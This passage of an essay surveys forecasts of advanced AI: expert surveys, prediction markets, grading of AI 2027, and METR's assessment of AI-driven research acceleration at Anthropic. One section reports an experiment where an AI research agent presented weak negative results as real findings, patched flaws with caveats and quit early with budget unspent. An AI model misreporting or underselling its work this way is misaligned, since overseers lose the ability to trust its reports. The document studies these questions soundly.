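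Companies can also pay for some of the missing data. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that hires experts to turn their work into training exercises. A specialist in buying foreign companies with borrowed money, for example, might supply documents, spreadsheets and a list of what a good result must contain. This is quicker than waiting for AI to spread through the economy, but unlike pretraining as Patel describes it, it needs an expert in every field. The AI also learns what the expert considers a good deal, and the expert may not find out for years whether the deal was good.

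These replies make a complete standstill after an SAR unlikely, but they do not show that TED-AI would follow soon. TED-AI must match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so slow progress in a few fields could delay it considerably. This would not necessarily delay an encounter with highly capable AI, because an AI that far surpassed people in most fields would be highly capable even if it still taught history badly.

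### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) extend the doubt to AI research itself. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a clear measure of success and on open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. The agent had six days per question, $3,000 to spend on calls to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, further credits for running experiments, and access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if for a leading conference. The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

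In both runs the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. It tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. It stopped early, with more than half its Anthropic budget unspent. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was run on one of the questions and had nearly all the same problems.

The agent got AI reviews of its drafts dozens of times, and none recommended acceptance. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agent added caveats when it should have started again. Better automatic reviewing alone would therefore not have been enough to fix these papers.

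Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred approach to each question. The experiment also lacks a human comparison, since the original authors had spent months on their questions and nobody knows how a typical researcher would have done in six days. The agent finished hours before the deadline, though, so the time limit probably doesn't explain its shortcomings. Companies have since released stronger models.

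An earlier test from the same project went much better. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed human help once, because it made the avoidable mistake of losing track of where it had stored some login details. AI seems to be better at messy tasks like this one, where it is always clear what counts as finishing, than at deciding what is worth doing.

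The group would need to measure the chasm more than once to show that it is growing. They plan to repeat the research test regularly, but so far the best support for this claim is the Redwood researcher's impression that judgement improves slowly.

Forecasters who expect earlier dates judge current AI very differently. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and in the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the rejected papers, unless the company's internal models were much better or the median researcher has less taste than one might expect. The Redwood researcher suggests a way to reconcile them, since much progress in AI comes from fairly unoriginal research. AI systems that were very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed it up a lot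 while people supplied the ideas. This explains how AI could accelerate research before it can do open-ended work, but an SAR has to do research without people supplying the ideas.

### People and institutions

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect AI to change society slowly because people and organisations have to change too. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They think these delays could be shortened, and want researchers to work out how to test drugs faster.

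Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared AI with electricity and the internet, and its subtitle offered an alternative to seeing AI as "a potential superintelligence". In 2026 they still expect institutions to set the pace, but they have taken up recursive self-improvement more actively, making the measurement of progress towards it one of four research priorities. Williams thinks the best arguments of this kind concern speed and scale, and don't show that people who expect superintelligence are wrong about the direction.

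In a note of September 2026, Narayanan uses programming as a precedent for other office work. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. He expects the same in most office work, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work between those tasks. He also thinks it is good that people remain a bottleneck, because this keeps them in control, and he considers fully automated AI research a suitable target for regulation. His forecast therefore depends partly on companies keeping people involved when they could do without them.

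*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the 2025 essay, argued that people adopt AI quickly even in cautious professions. It cited a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and another in which 62% of programmers already used it. These figures show that people will use AI before their institutions have adapted. Kapoor and colleagues could accept them and still expect slow change in medicine or law, because the figures don't show that the institutions work any faster.

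An encounter, though, depends more on whether people use AI than on how much AI changes society. A lawyer who consults an AI every day is in contact with it even if the courts work as before. Slow institutions could therefore delay cures for diseases by decades while barely delaying an encounter.

### The delay between ability and use

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives separate forecasts for what AI can do and for how widely people use it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, written before METR's November assessment, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His "diffusion gap" is the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs. His "superhuman gap" is the time from AGI until AI is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields, though a different AI may excel in each field.

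| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Diffusion gap | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | No figure |
| Superhuman gap | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |

He gives no 75% figure for diffusion because he thinks other changes will have made the idea obsolete by then. He bases his median of 10 years partly on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them, and partly on signs that AI is spreading faster. Regulation accounts for much of the chance he gives to a gap longer than three years, and almost all of the chance he gives to one longer than ten.

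Adding the medians gives 2044 for AI doing half of knowledge work, but the median of the total is usually later than the sum of the medians when the delays are independent and have a small chance of being very long. Alexander's most likely scenario is much earlier, with AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s.

People who expect a short gap argue that AI can organise its own adoption. A firm that bought computers in the 1980s needed technicians and training, whereas an AGI could set itself up and teach the staff. Alexander accepts this argument and thinks it becomes decisive once AI is superintelligent. Although this would solve the problem of firms lacking the skills to adopt AI, it would not remove legal delays, since an AI that is ready to practise medicine may still have to wait for a licence.

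The diffusion gap overstates the wait for an encounter, because people can meet a system long before it does half of all office work. Alexander's median superhuman gap is shorter than his median diffusion gap, so he thinks AI will probably surpass human geniuses before human-level AI has spread that widely. Many people's first encounter with an AI at least as good as a human colleague could then be with one far better than any colleague.

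### What present methods may lack

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image recognition and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He favors "world models", which would learn how the physical world works and predict the results of actions. He has a stake in the question because his company, AMI, raised a reported $1 billion to build world models (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

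LeCun's case has changed as language models have improved. In 2023 he argued that their errors would accumulate. If every step has a 1% chance of going wrong and nothing can be repaired, only 37% of 100-step answers come out right, and almost no 1,000-step ones. The long proofs and programs of 2026 show that this argument overlooked an AI's ability to check and repair its work. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that by October 2026 LeCun was granting that language models excel at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. He now argues that they are limited in dealing with the physical world, which is much harder to predict. He points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere.

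LeCun also argues that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as the largest language models have read. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) reports his estimate that a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) of about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or 115 terabytes in total.

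The calculation shows that text is a small part of what people experience, but it does not show that vision is essential to intelligence. Much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, and children born blind grow up to be intelligent. The argument is also about models trained only on text, and GPT-5 could already work with images in 2025.

Other possible missing ingredients have more to do with thinking. Alexander worries that AI may need to learn continuously, and that written notes may not make up for its poor memory. According to 杨, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, and that AI needs to try things out in simulated worlds to develop physical intuition. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large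 models within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature".

Patel held this view until recently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he recalls that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. If he is right, it doesn't matter much that today's models lack something, because automated researchers could look for it.

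This reply works well if many quick experiments would uncover the missing ingredient. It works less well if finding it takes an unusual idea and the judgement to abandon a failing approach, which is where the agent in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues did worst. Even then, engineering that takes little effort would let human researchers test their own ideas much faster, so a missing ingredient is a better reason to be uncertain about the date than to be confident that it is late.

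LeCun's view also leaves room for an early encounter. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, calls AGI a flawed goal and argues that AI should specialise and become superhuman in its specialties. A system that outdid every mathematician but could not learn to drive would fall short of human-level intelligence as LeCun describes it, but it would still be highly capable, with a pattern of abilities very unlike a human's.

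## Surveys, expert panels and the record of past forecasts

LeCun, Erdil and Kokotajlo have argued for their views at length, but most people who work on AI have never published a forecast, so finding out what they expect requires asking them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when they expected "high-level machine intelligence". The median answers were a 50% chance by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The research project AI Impacts has run a larger survey four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, all of whom had published at leading AI venues.

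The 2023 round shows how much a question's wording can matter. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

| Milestone | 50% chance by, 2022 survey | 50% chance by, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
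| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the 2023 survey's dates for these two milestones are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, so the gap shouldn't reflect the time AI would take to spread through the economy. They don't know what explains it. One possibility is that the people asked about occupations had just been thinking about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, and this brought the hardest cases to mind.

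The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Some respondents named the years by which the chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance of arrival within a set number of years. The second group's answers tended to imply later dates.

Analysts then have to turn thousands of answers into one forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, both of which involve judgement. If three people put the chance of some milestone by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50% but the median is 40%, so whether 2047 becomes the headline date depends on which one the analyst uses. Adamczewski's own analysis of the 2023 answers gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He warns against quoting a single year, which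 would hide the 55-year gap between those dates.

Survey respondents may also differ from AI researchers as a whole. Sarma and colleagues note that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which reduces this concern. But even a representative sample of AI researchers may not be good at forecasting.

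Respondents in the 2024 round of the survey were badly wrong about mathematics. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

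AI Impacts surveys a fresh group of researchers each time, so it is hard to tell whether people have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

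In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It also asked when this would happen, if it does. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
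- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. Assuming AGI arrives, the median expert gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the two medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%), and the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation is rough, because the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

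The definition is also demanding. An AI would not qualify if it met the standard in every occupation except history teaching, where it managed 85% of the tasks, or if a company kept it for its own use. The panel's forecast is closer to an encounter than the AI Futures Project's milestones are, because AGI must be on sale and customers could therefore use it, but the definition does not cover how the system thinks.

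The institute repeated a question about AI's effect on society to measure how views have changed since 2025. The question used a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised, with credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. Individual forecasts changed more than the averages suggest, as 15% of participants raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

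The institute could check one forecast from the same wave almost at once. In April the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had launched that model two weeks before the survey opened, which means much of the progress the panel was trying to predict had already happened.

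The experts' answers about time horizons also imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies that the next doubling would take almost three years. They may have expected an abrupt slowdown, or they may have put less thought into the more distant date. If the latter, their date for AGI, which is 20 years further away, deserves even less confidence.

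An earlier wave had a more basic problem. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the closest to reality, and reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. But a respondent who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and the other 70% something slower could also be certain that the rapid scenario wouldn't happen. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

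*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, so anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids both problems, because panel members could give any date, and the institute asked directly for the chance that a majority would agree.

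### Metaculus and its resolution criteria

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Its best-known question on this subject is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). To count, a single system has to meet four conditions, which are reproduced by Longterm Wiki and Manifold's page of the same name. A very capable AI could fail some of them for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

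| Condition | How a very capable AI could fail |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine | It might know too much, think too strangely or refuse to pretend to be human |
| Put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware | It might never have learned to control a body |
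| Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions | Unlikely to fail, since leading models are very strong here |
| Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Unlikely to fail, for the same reason |

The Metaculus question could therefore stay open for years after an AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, cured several diseases and taken over a company's research, because that AI could not build a model car. An AI unlike us could also fail the Turing test, as Turing foresaw. If such an AI arrived and people recognised it, the encounter would have happened even though the question was still unresolved.

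Metaculus' related question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, is meant to have easier conditions. One is that the system must score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance test, after being trained on fewer than ten SAT papers. Nearly every recent language model was trained on a large part of the internet, which probably included many more. The limit made sense in 2020 to prevent memorisation, but it now rules systems out because of how companies train them.

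The criteria could also be too easy to meet. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a prediction market on whether the system that resolves the Metaculus question will fall short of AGI, perhaps because it is too rigid to develop new abilities. Traders put the chance at 76%, but there were only seven of them, so the figure is very weak evidence.

The median forecast on Metaculus' main question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has moved a lot. It was once 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In February 2025 the median was April 2030, with a 25% chance by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. By October 2025 the median had moved to October 2033. It was September 2032 in March 2026 and 15 April 2030 after the AI Futures Project's November update.

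The median is now almost exactly where it was 21 months ago, in February 2025, so the expected wait has fallen from just over five years to just under three and a half. Between December 2024 and October 2025, the median for weakly general AI moved from December 2026 to October 2027, so the event stayed about two years away (Anthony, 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*).

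Metaculus is not an independent check on the forecasts in earlier sections. Its users list the AI Futures Project's November update among the key factors for the AGI question, so part of the agreement may come from people reading the same analysis.

None of these surveys, panels or questions gives a date for AI that is unlike humans. The closest are questions in the 2023 survey about what AI will be like in 2043. About four in five researchers thought it likely that AI would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and a similar share thought it likely that AI would talk like a human expert on most topics. About seven in ten thought it would often surprise people. Together these answers describe AI that talks like a person but works less like one. However, surprising people doesn't make AI unlike humans, since human chess champions do it too. The answers also describe only 2043, so they don't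 show when researchers expect AI to become like this.

### How past forecasts have fared

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and sits on the institute's panel, compared forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His main examples, including some of his own forecasts, are below.

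| What was forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | Todd | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
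| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that, at low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

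Some later forecasters made the same error. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions made in mid-January 2026. By early March, the prediction for the 50% time horizon on software tasks already looked too low.

Forecasters underestimated what AI could do and how much AI companies would sell, but they did much better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

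His verdict on company leaders seems hard to reconcile with AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which by September had marked only one of five settled predictions as correct. The correct prediction was that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code.

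The two records differ partly because they treat late predictions differently. Todd says that what company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, which he considers a small error, but a ledger that checks predictions against a deadline would count most of those as failures. The ledger also collects "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than average. One of its failures came from Geoffrey Hinton, an academic pioneer of AI, who expected AI to replace radiologists.

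An error of up to threefold matters more over a longer period. If company leaders underestimate the time to AGI by the same proportion, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years could mean anything from two to nine.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* includes many numerical predictions so that people can check the scenario later. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked it in February 2026 and estimated, from measurable quantities only, that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to 75%. Todd, citing the *AI 2027* team's August update, gives a range of 70–90%.

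The scenario's accuracy varied a lot by subject. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, barely above the 72% at the start. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The revenue forecast for September 2026 was further off. It put the largest AI company at $38 billion a year, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

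The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by category and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They had reasons for preferring the lower figure, but people who grade their own scenario can choose among several defensible averages.

Stretching the scenario's timeline from its publication in April 2025 converts a pace into a date. The dates below assume that AI takes over coding 21 months after publication and that superintelligence follows 11 months later.

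| Actual pace compared with the scenario | All coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

The bottom row matches Lifland and Kokotajlo's calculation for a 65% pace. They added that growth in computing power and staff would probably slow, which moved the period between automated coding and superintelligence to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

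This check supports the scenario's account of 2025 much better than its account of 2027. The 2025 numbers mostly followed trends that were already visible. The jump to superintelligence depends on AI speeding up its own development, and a forecast could be exactly right about revenue and test scores and still be wrong about that.

### Two forecasters who changed their minds

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks how more than a dozen forecasters have changed their dates since about 2023. The records of Kokotajlo and Lifland go back further. These are their median dates for AGI:

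| When they gave it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The older entries are only roughly comparable. Kokotajlo's first two are medians estimated from the 30% and later 40% chance he gave for 2040. His November 2020 entry was for a "point of no return", not AGI itself.

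Kokotajlo made the largest change to his forecast, about 40 years, before ChatGPT existed. From November 2020 to January 2026, his median stayed between 2027 and 2030. Lifland started with a much later date, partly because he suspected that people who join AI safety are inclined to expect AGI soon. In 2022 he moved his date ten years earlier after AI did far better than he had expected on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. He has since moved most of the way towards Kokotajlo's forecast.

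Forecasters should change their forecasts when they get new evidence, but if they can tell which way the next change will go, they should make it now. Kokotajlo's median moved later several times in 2025, and his forecasts have moved earlier throughout 2026. Swings of two or three years within a year suggest that a difference of that size between two published medians means little.

### From test scores to a much larger event

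If forecasters keep underestimating AI, it seems natural to move all their dates earlier. The Navier–Stokes proof gives one way to estimate by how much. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave no more than 30%. If the chance is the same every year, those figures imply the following chances for the first year, which is roughly when the proof came:

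| Chance by 2040 | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|
| 81% | 10% |
| 60% | 6% |
| 30% | 2% |

The proof was surprising on all three views, but four or five times as likely on the most optimistic as on the most pessimistic. This is a good reason to trust the optimists more about mathematics, but a weaker reason to trust them more about AGI, which the panel defines as covering every non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost.

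Most of the many underestimates in Todd's record also happened for the same reason, because progress sped up after 2024 and people were slow to believe it would last. Together, these are closer to one piece of evidence than to many. The record covers only 18 months, when the trend happened to favour people who expected fast progress. A similar exercise in early 2026, limited to SWE-bench Verified, would have favoured their critics.

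Forecasters have also said in advance which results would change their minds. In a study by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. They agreed that AI beating people at day-long research tasks on one test would barely change their estimates, because many already expected that by 2027. AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects would change them more, but even then the two groups' median estimates were only 20.5% and 18%.

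Those forecasters may have been too cautious about the acceleration itself, but the distinction they drew is sensible. Most of the tests in Todd's table have clear right answers, while forecasts that AGI will arrive later usually rest on doubts about AI's ability to do work without them. Passing the tests years earlier than forecast therefore does little to resolve those doubts. A few good papers from an AI that chose its own questions would address them directly.

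The researchers surveyed in 2024 also seem to have been wrong about the order of events. Their date for a famous proof by AI, 2054, is seven years later than the 2023 survey's date for machines that outperform humans at every task. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, but researchers evidently thought such a proof would be one of AI's last achievements. AI produced one while it still did worse than people at some ordinary jobs. People had judged the problem by how hard it is for humans, which is a poor guide to what an AI with very different strengths will do next.

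## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Forecasts of superintelligence by about 2028 depend on AI making AI research faster. If this has already begun, the companies that build AI should have evidence of it in their records. In 2026, one of these companies let outsiders examine its records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try those models itself,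 according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still saw more than it had expected to. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. AP (2026) led with the simpler claim that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

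The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

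The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The alternatives change other things, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. Someone with only the index could therefore reasonably think Anthropic had barely sped up. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than other developers do.

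Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, the scores could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The newest unreleased models make that less plausible, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Forecasters could infer little about next year from a one-off jump, but if AI is speeding up research, it should continue to do so. The increase may still look larger than it is, because Anthropic progressed rather slowly before late 2025.

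METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in its computing power for training. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees disagree about this, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

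Lifland and colleagues convert these figures into a speed-up of about 1.7x from AI alone. To get this number, one treats the causes as factors that multiply. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and everything else contributes 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15, and the two multiply to 2. The answer varies a lot with the inputs:

| Overall acceleration | AI's contribution if its share is 80% | If its share is 50% |
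|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.23x | 1.14x |
| 2x | 1.74x | 1.41x |
| 3x | 2.41x | 1.73x |

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that other people were surprised, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier.

### The redactions

Outsiders can't check METR's main conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding,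 which is very important for forecasts.

Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that they made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Readers who trust METR have reason to believe in the acceleration more firmly than the published index alone would justify, but they can't tell how much more.

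### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has to track whether AI is speeding up its own development because its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026) summarises the two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

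Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

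Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, which a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The policy allows this, so the announcement does not mean that Anthropic has seen AI double its pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her own opinion, METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

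### From faster work to faster progress

When AI lets researchers finish some tasks ten times as fast, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because the other tasks still take time. Suppose a project takes ten days, five of them spent coding. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the project would still take five days, so the researcher would be only twice as fast. In practice the gain can be somewhat larger, because researchers can switch to projects that need more coding.

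Kwa (2026), a METR researcher also giving his own opinion, applied this reasoning to Anthropic. Its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, they became 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as productive under a standard economic formula. The result hardly changes with different assumptions about how well extra code substitutes for other work.

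Research also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt models the speed of research as proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

An eightfold increase in code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive. If computing power stays on its usual trend, that speeds up research by a factor of only 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

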